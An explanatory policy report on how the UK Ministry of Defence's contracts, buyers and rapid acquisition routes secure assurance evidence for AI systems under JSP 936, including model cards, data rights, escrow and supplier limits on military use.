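The RAF asked for monthly reports on risks and quarterly reviews of performance, quality and compliance. A team today could use similar reports and reviews to collect evidence for JSP 936. Under the contract, if any AI goes into service, the programme or user that wants it is responsible for a further contract. This suits an experiment, but the team that later puts the AI into service may find that nobody recorded where the training data came from.

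Adding a duty after the contract is signed is slower and may cost more. Under Red Kite's change procedure, the company normally has 15 working days to reply with a costed proposal. It can refuse a change that would materially alter the nature and scope of the work, including its risk profile.

The more recent Dstl draft, from July 2026, also has no AI term in its general conditions or list of DEFCONs. It leaves the detailed requirements to individual purchase orders, where a team could add AI duties. Some of its ordinary terms would also help. For example, final reports must contain enough technical detail "to permit independent reproduction" of any process or system the contractor develops. For a trained model, this would arguably include the data and training settings.

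Other terms in the draft are less helpful. The MOD gives no warranty that the information it supplies is complete, accurate or fit for any purpose. A company that trains a model on MOD images would therefore have no contractual promise about their quality, although JSP 936 requires someone to assure where the images came from. Under DEFCON 705, the intellectual property condition for research, a contractor may supply some technical information in a "limited rights" version. The MOD can share this version only with UK government departments and certain service providers, which could be a problem if the MOD wants a rival company to retrain the model.

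Under the draft, a contractor that learns of Russian or Belarusian products or services in what it supplies must notify the MOD in writing and put an equivalent duty in all relevant subcontracts. The MOD could use the same approach to require disclosure of third-party models and data, including the hidden American model.

The team would do better to specify each item it wants from the company, such as a record of data sources by a certain date, than to use a clause that only requires it to comply with JSP 936. Most of the directive's duties fall on MOD staff, so the two sides could easily disagree about which ones the company had taken on. In the Dstl draft, the contract's terms and schedules also take precedence over documents it only refers to if they conflict.

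The supplier may set its own limits on use. Hogan Lovells uses a fictional case to show how disputes can arise when these limits conflict with operational need, especially after a fast purchase. For example, the American developer's licence might forbid military use, which the Army should find out before it signs.

### Model cards, system cards and the evidence behind them

Once the contract is in force, the supplier has to produce the evidence, and the DAIC has begun to standardise the form it takes. According to CSIS, the DAIC's AI Assurance Framework contains a model card template, guidance on assurance questions and a risk assessment process that follows the directive's five ratings. The DAIC is still developing the framework through live projects.

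The AI Practitioner's Handbook, published in 2026, gives suppliers templates and checklists. Whittaker explains that teams need model cards, data cards describing the data, and system cards covering the whole system and its surroundings. Suppliers update the model cards as the work goes on. Suppliers don't need a RAISO, but Whittaker expects many to have someone in a similar role who can deal with the MOD's assurance staff.

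The system card matters because a good model can be part of a dangerous system. If the depot vehicle's model reliably detects a person 20 metres away, but the loaded vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, the vehicle could still hit someone even though the model card accurately reports good detection.

A card is also only a summary, and the handbook is guidance, so the contract should require both the cards and the test results behind them. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, had already proposed a system card for UK national security bodies. It also called for clauses requiring suppliers to share information, guidance on the evidence needed to support each card, and more investment in staff who could review the cards. These additions are as important as the template, because a supplier can fill in every box without providing evidence that a reviewer can check.

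Without this evidence, the MOD may be unable to use the model again, because the risk owner must be satisfied that they can see an existing model's assumptions, dependencies and known weaknesses before anyone reuses or retrains it. A model trained on classified data must also have at least the same classification as that data. If the company retrains its vehicle's model on secret footage, it can't simply sell the improved version to factories, so it would need to keep the two versions separate from the start.

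### Acceptance and use

At acceptance, the MOD decides whether the system and its evidence meet the contract. Under the Dstl draft, the MOD has "a reasonable time" after delivery to reject goods, and if it doesn't reject them in that time, it counts as having accepted them. That may suit a batch of radios, but a vehicle delivered in May might not be driven in snow until December, by which time the Army could have lost its right to reject it.

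The team can avoid this by agreeing the acceptance tests in advance and making acceptance depend on passing them, in winter conditions if necessary. Acceptance should also wait until the company finds its missing data records, because it will have less incentive to look for them once it has been paid. The MOD might still claim damages later, but the draft caps the contractor's liability for many kinds of loss at £5 million. The cap does not apply to death or injury caused by the contractor's negligence.

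After acceptance, MOD users must monitor the system, but the company may hold the data and expertise they need. The vehicle's logs might sit on the company's servers, and only its engineers might know how to read them. If the company can also change the software remotely without notice, the Army could end up relying on a model it has never tested or accepted. The contract therefore needs to give the Army access to the logs, set a price for retraining and require notice of every update. CSIS finds that the MOD has not yet turned its monitoring duty into concrete contract terms.

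## Do the MOD's contracts and buyers secure that evidence in practice?

By its own account, the MOD was at an early stage of securing this evidence in late 2025. *Laying the Groundwork*, published that October, described the MOD's work on responsible AI as at "a formative stage". The MOD's component organisations had told it they urgently needed more consistent contract terms and more staff who could assess AI.

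The MOD based the report on statements by its RAISOs, one nominated by each of 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. In just under a year, over half of the component organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, several had updated their internal policies, and some had adapted the DAIC's assurance framework to their own work. A minority were not yet using AI.

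Defence Equipment and Support wrote that the challenge of acquiring, managing, assuring and integrating AI "should not be understated". It added that it could "rightly claim" to be a world leader in AI if it succeeded. The published passage states this as an ambition and names no contract that has secured the evidence.

This is a self-assessment, and the MOD published neither the RAISO statements nor the evidence behind them. The MOD concluded that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity", but did not say how many AI systems it has or how many had passed, failed or skipped an ethical risk assessment. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, puts the number of AI initiatives across the MOD at more than 400. The self-assessment's admissions are probably more reliable than its praise, though an organisation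 that reports a staff shortage may also be arguing for a bigger budget.

The MOD also promised to carry out "the report's recommendations", but the report doesn't list any. On contracts, it goes no further than encouraging RAISOs to develop suitable terms with commercial teams. RAISOs must submit a statement every year, but no later edition of the report appears to have been published by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the contract terms have improved.

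### Too few people to judge the evidence

All the RAISO statements cited a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the MOD called its most significant challenge. The shortage affects contracts because a commercial officer who doesn't know that developers and verifiers need separate data won't think to ask a bidder for proof that the data are separate.

The House of Commons Defence Committee had already examined the problem in a 2025 report with a chapter on skills and the workforce. The committee saw few areas of defence that would not benefit from AI, so a shortage of expertise would affect almost all of them. According to CSIS, the committee found that AI expertise had limited influence on buying decisions. The government's response covers the DAIC's work on central guidance and assurance frameworks. The MOD also aims to recruit outside experts, train some existing staff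 to a high level and give everyone else a basic understanding of AI.

Interviews with government and industry representatives give a similar picture. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 such interviews, conducted between August and October 2025, and a review of published guidance. CETaS produced the study with support from an Imperial College London centre that works on economic competitiveness. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in the MOD's testing of technology generally, but described its assurance of AI as "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues regarded assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and valued it less than delivery.

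The 15 interviews also covered the intelligence agencies and the police, so only some concerned the MOD, and they can't show how common these views are. But they help to explain the weak demand for evidence. Karner and colleagues report that procurement specialists may not know what assurance evidence they can request, and that some buyers assume every product on sale has already been through assurance. One interviewee, however, found JSP 936 useful for "anchoring and orientating" conversations with the MOD and the Army, though it needed more detail.

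Several interviewees considered outside assurance companies essential, because the MOD can't do all the work itself. But these companies often lack access to the training data and to details of how the military will use a system. They have no recognised certificate to prove their own quality, and short contracts give them little reason to invest. Hiring one also doesn't solve the MOD's skills problem, since someone in the MOD still has to judge the quality of the company's work.

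One interviewee favoured having the government set the criteria and thresholds, contractors test against them, and the government then validate the result. This seems the most promising option, because suppliers would do most of the testing but would not make the final judgement on their own products. It would need thresholds that JSP 936 does not contain. CSIS recommends that the DAIC publish a minimum level of assurance for each of the five ethical risk ratings.

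Cockburn and Farrow reached a compatible conclusion in June 2026 by reviewing the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, how people interact with AI, and ethics. According to an AI-generated summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. A review of requirements can show where teams are likely to struggle, but not how many have.

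The MOD has started to train its buyers. In March 2025, Commercial X, a team in the National Armaments Director Group, took the first recruits onto a programme for officers who buy experimental technology. It also developed a course called "How to buy AI" with the DAIC. CSIS considers this important early work but too small for the volume of AI the MOD plans to buy. It proposes basic training for every procurement officer and specialist training for those who manage riskier purchases. Training every officer makes sense because companies increasingly include AI in products they sell as something else, and an officer who doesn't notice the AI won't apply JSP 936.

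Terminology is a problem too. In December 2025, a year after publishing JSP 936, the MOD consulted its ethics panel on updating its responsible AI policy. Members asked it to explain what "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI" mean, according to the MOD's minutes. A supplier that takes "assurance" to mean a set of accuracy tests will price and deliver much less work than the directive requires.

### What the standard terms leave out

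Better-trained buyers would still have to work with contract terms that predate modern AI. Di Cooke, who wrote the CSIS brief, argues that the DEFCONs on intellectual property and technical data were written for patents, designs and technical documents. An AI system also depends on its training data, the data used to evaluate it, its configuration files and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Under terms written for hardware, the Army could receive a complete manual for its depot vehicle without any of the material it would need to retrain the vision model.

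That criticism is fair. Ordinary terms can sometimes cover more than their drafters intended, as Dstl's clause on reproducible reports might, but the MOD would have to win that argument after a dispute had begun. Naming the data in the contract would be cheaper.

CSIS overstates what JSP 936 already provides. Its brief correctly quotes the directive's line that contracting conditions "should consider" through-life support, including access to data, algorithms and models. But it later says that JSP 936 "requires" this, and refers to the directive's "right of access" to weights, training data and evaluation code. The directive only recommends access, and gives the MOD no such right against a supplier. CSIS also says the MOD is required to assess foreign export controls, while the directive says only that it "should". These errors strengthen the case for new clauses, because JSP 936 gives the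 MOD less than the brief implies.

CSIS proposes several such clauses and a faster way to approve updates. It doesn't estimate what they would cost, but the table lists the costs that would probably follow.

| Proposal | Likely cost to the supplier | Likely cost to the MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in data, weights and configuration files | Less control over its most valuable property | Higher prices or fewer bidders |
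| Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds copies | Preparing and updating each deposit | Fees, and staff who can run what it recovers |
| Disclosure of third-party models, components and hosting countries | Tracing its own suppliers and revealing commercial secrets | Staff to check the disclosures |
| Funded upkeep | Keeping engineers available for years | Money it can't move to other projects |
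| Agreed triggers for retraining | Retraining when the contract demands it | Monitoring good enough to detect a trigger |
| A faster route for routine updates | Showing that an update is routine | The risk of missing a harmful change |

Disclosure should probably come first, because it is fairly cheap and the MOD can't negotiate rights over a component it doesn't know about. CSIS would require it at contract award and again after any material change, such as a new model in the depot vehicle.

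Data rights are more expensive, particularly for small companies that may have little to sell apart from their model. CSIS recognises this and would match the MOD's rights to the needs of each mission. New sources of data will make the question of rights more pressing. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 the UK gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. If a British company trains a model there for the MOD, the contract will need to settle who owns the model and whether the company can sell it to anyone else.

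Escrow is meant for cases where a supplier goes bankrupt, leaves the market or refuses to cooperate. In the depot vehicle's case, the company could deposit its own code, weights and factory footage, but not the American developer's training data, which it never had. If the company later retrained the model on secret footage, the third party would need clearance to hold the new version. The deposit would also go out of date with every update. CSIS therefore adds a right for the MOD to step in, a successor company named in advance, and minimum notice before a supplier can withdraw or change the service.

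If a contract pays only for delivery, monitoring depends on the supplier's goodwill, and the model can get worse without anyone noticing. A protected budget for upkeep fixes this, although it could make the original supplier harder to replace.

CSIS would have the contract list the triggers for retraining, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators, and name the person who must decide. It gives routine decisions to the RAISO, which is an odd choice because the RAISO doesn't test or certify systems. An engineer on the project would be better placed to make them, and could refer serious cases upwards.

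The faster route for updates would separate routine changes, such as retraining on new data from the same operating conditions, from material ones, such as a new model design or a new environment. The MOD needs a distinction like this if it wants monthly updates. But even a routine update needs regression tests, so the time saved should come from approvals and paperwork.

The MOD prefers to adapt existing risk processes, keep requirements flexible and improve its policy as projects gain experience, rather than set uniform rules. This is reasonable, because a clause written for targeting software would not suit a tool that sorts job applications. But standard clauses need not mean identical contracts, since CSIS would apply its heavier terms only above a defined threshold. Standard clauses would also save a small supplier from negotiating different AI terms with the Army, the RAF and the Navy.

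### Does a three-month purchase leave time for assurance?

Since 1 April 2026 the MOD has sorted its purchases into three segments with different time targets. The defence minister Luke Pollard said the targets were two years for major platforms, one year for modular upgrades and three-month acquisition cycles for "rapid commercial exploitation", according to UK Defence Journal. The fastest segment covers software, AI and off-the-shelf drones, according to *Segmentation shake up* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

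It is not entirely clear what has to happen within the three months. In the Treasury's wording, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the two slower targets run "to contract", while the fast segment has "three-month cycles". Burges Salmon reads the fast target as contracting within three months, repeatedly. If only the contract has to be signed in that time, much of the assurance can come afterwards, but if each cycle has to deliver something soldiers can use, there is far less time for it.

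Three months could be enough for a low-risk tool under either reading. It would be harder for the object-recognition model from the earlier example, which needed 897 successful trials across daylight, dusk and snow. That is 69 trials a week over 13 weeks, which a team could manage if it already had suitable images. If it had no images of snow and the cycle began in May, it would have to wait for winter.

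The MOD's drone-swarm competition is a real example to compare against, whichever route it used. Its three planned stages take more than three months in total, which suggests that three months is long enough to choose a promising supplier and sign a first contract, but too short to finish assuring a risky system.

A short first contract could therefore pay mainly for testing, with the next one depending on the results. CSIS similarly proposes that each cycle must produce evidence in proportion to its risk rating. Used this way, repeated contracts could improve assurance by giving the MOD regular chances to stop. The old system was not especially safe either. Contracts worth more than £20 million took an average of 6.5 years to award, and one government interviewee told Karner and colleagues that buying models like tanks would produce "one model a decade". Any early tests of an AI model would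 have been useless by the time the contract was awarded.

A team under pressure may sign first and leave the difficult terms for later. Hogan Lovells warns that urgent awards can leave basic questions open, such as who may approve a new use or which other systems will rely on the AI's output. Public procurement rules often limit how far the parties can change a contract after award, so a missing right to test data may be hard to add even if both sides want it.

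The United States has gone further in the same direction with a 30-day deployment mandate. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that this mandate undercuts the purpose of evaluation, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it. The British target allows about three times as long, but early delivery does not help a commander who has stopped trusting the tool.

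The MOD's leaders see delay as a danger too. The ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The leaders also want the MOD's intelligence tools to work quickly "with a high degree of assurance". Some members of the ethics panel asked for more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. These are good reasons to buy faster, but they don't show that the evidence can be produced as quickly.

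There is little experience yet to judge by. In October 2025 Pollard told Parliament that the MOD was still defining the fast segment and had no plans to spend through it that financial year, though it hoped to pilot some projects (Parallel Parliament). By December 2026 the route had been open for eight months. A fair test would compare the evidence the MOD held when it signed each contract with the evidence it held when people began to use the system.

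### When the supplier limits how the MOD can use its AI

Even if a contract gives the MOD every test result, the MOD may still be unable to use the system as it wishes, because some AI companies restrict military uses of their models. The buyer may see such restrictions as a private company interfering with a lawful government decision.

Hogan Lovells illustrates the problem with an imaginary tool called Raven Assist, which a British defence organisation buys in a hurry to sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid its use to select or guide lethal force, and allow the supplier to suspend the service if the customer breaks them. At first the tool only helps analysts. Then a contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a person made the decision, but the supplier replies that it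 wrote the restriction precisely to avoid involvement in such decisions.

Both positions are understandable, and the phrase "no lethal targeting" doesn't settle the matter. The law firm advises suppliers to back important restrictions with technical controls, such as access permissions and approval routes, rather than rely on wording. These controls would make the boundary clearer but also give the supplier more power to switch the tool off during an operation. Cole and Wilkinson report that people in Westminster already worry about a "kill switch" because Britain depends on American technology.

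In February 2026 the Pentagon came into dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to a guest article published by techUK, the US military faced losing a system embedded across its operations and had no adequate substitute. Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. The article describes this as a failure of assurance, because the government had no independent way to evaluate the model's behaviour.

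Independent tests could help to settle whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, but not whether a company may refuse to support a lawful use that it finds wrong, because that is a question about control.

If a developer says its model is unreliable for targeting, the MOD has to treat that as a warning about performance as well as a licensing problem, because it comes from the people who know the model best. This matters for JSP 936 because a team that still wanted to go ahead would need strong evidence of its own.

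For Raven Assist, the two sides could have agreed before signing which connected systems could use the output, and required a joint review before anyone added another. The MOD would also want enough notice before any suspension to move to another tool. Even then, it would need analysts who could still sort the sensor data without the AI.
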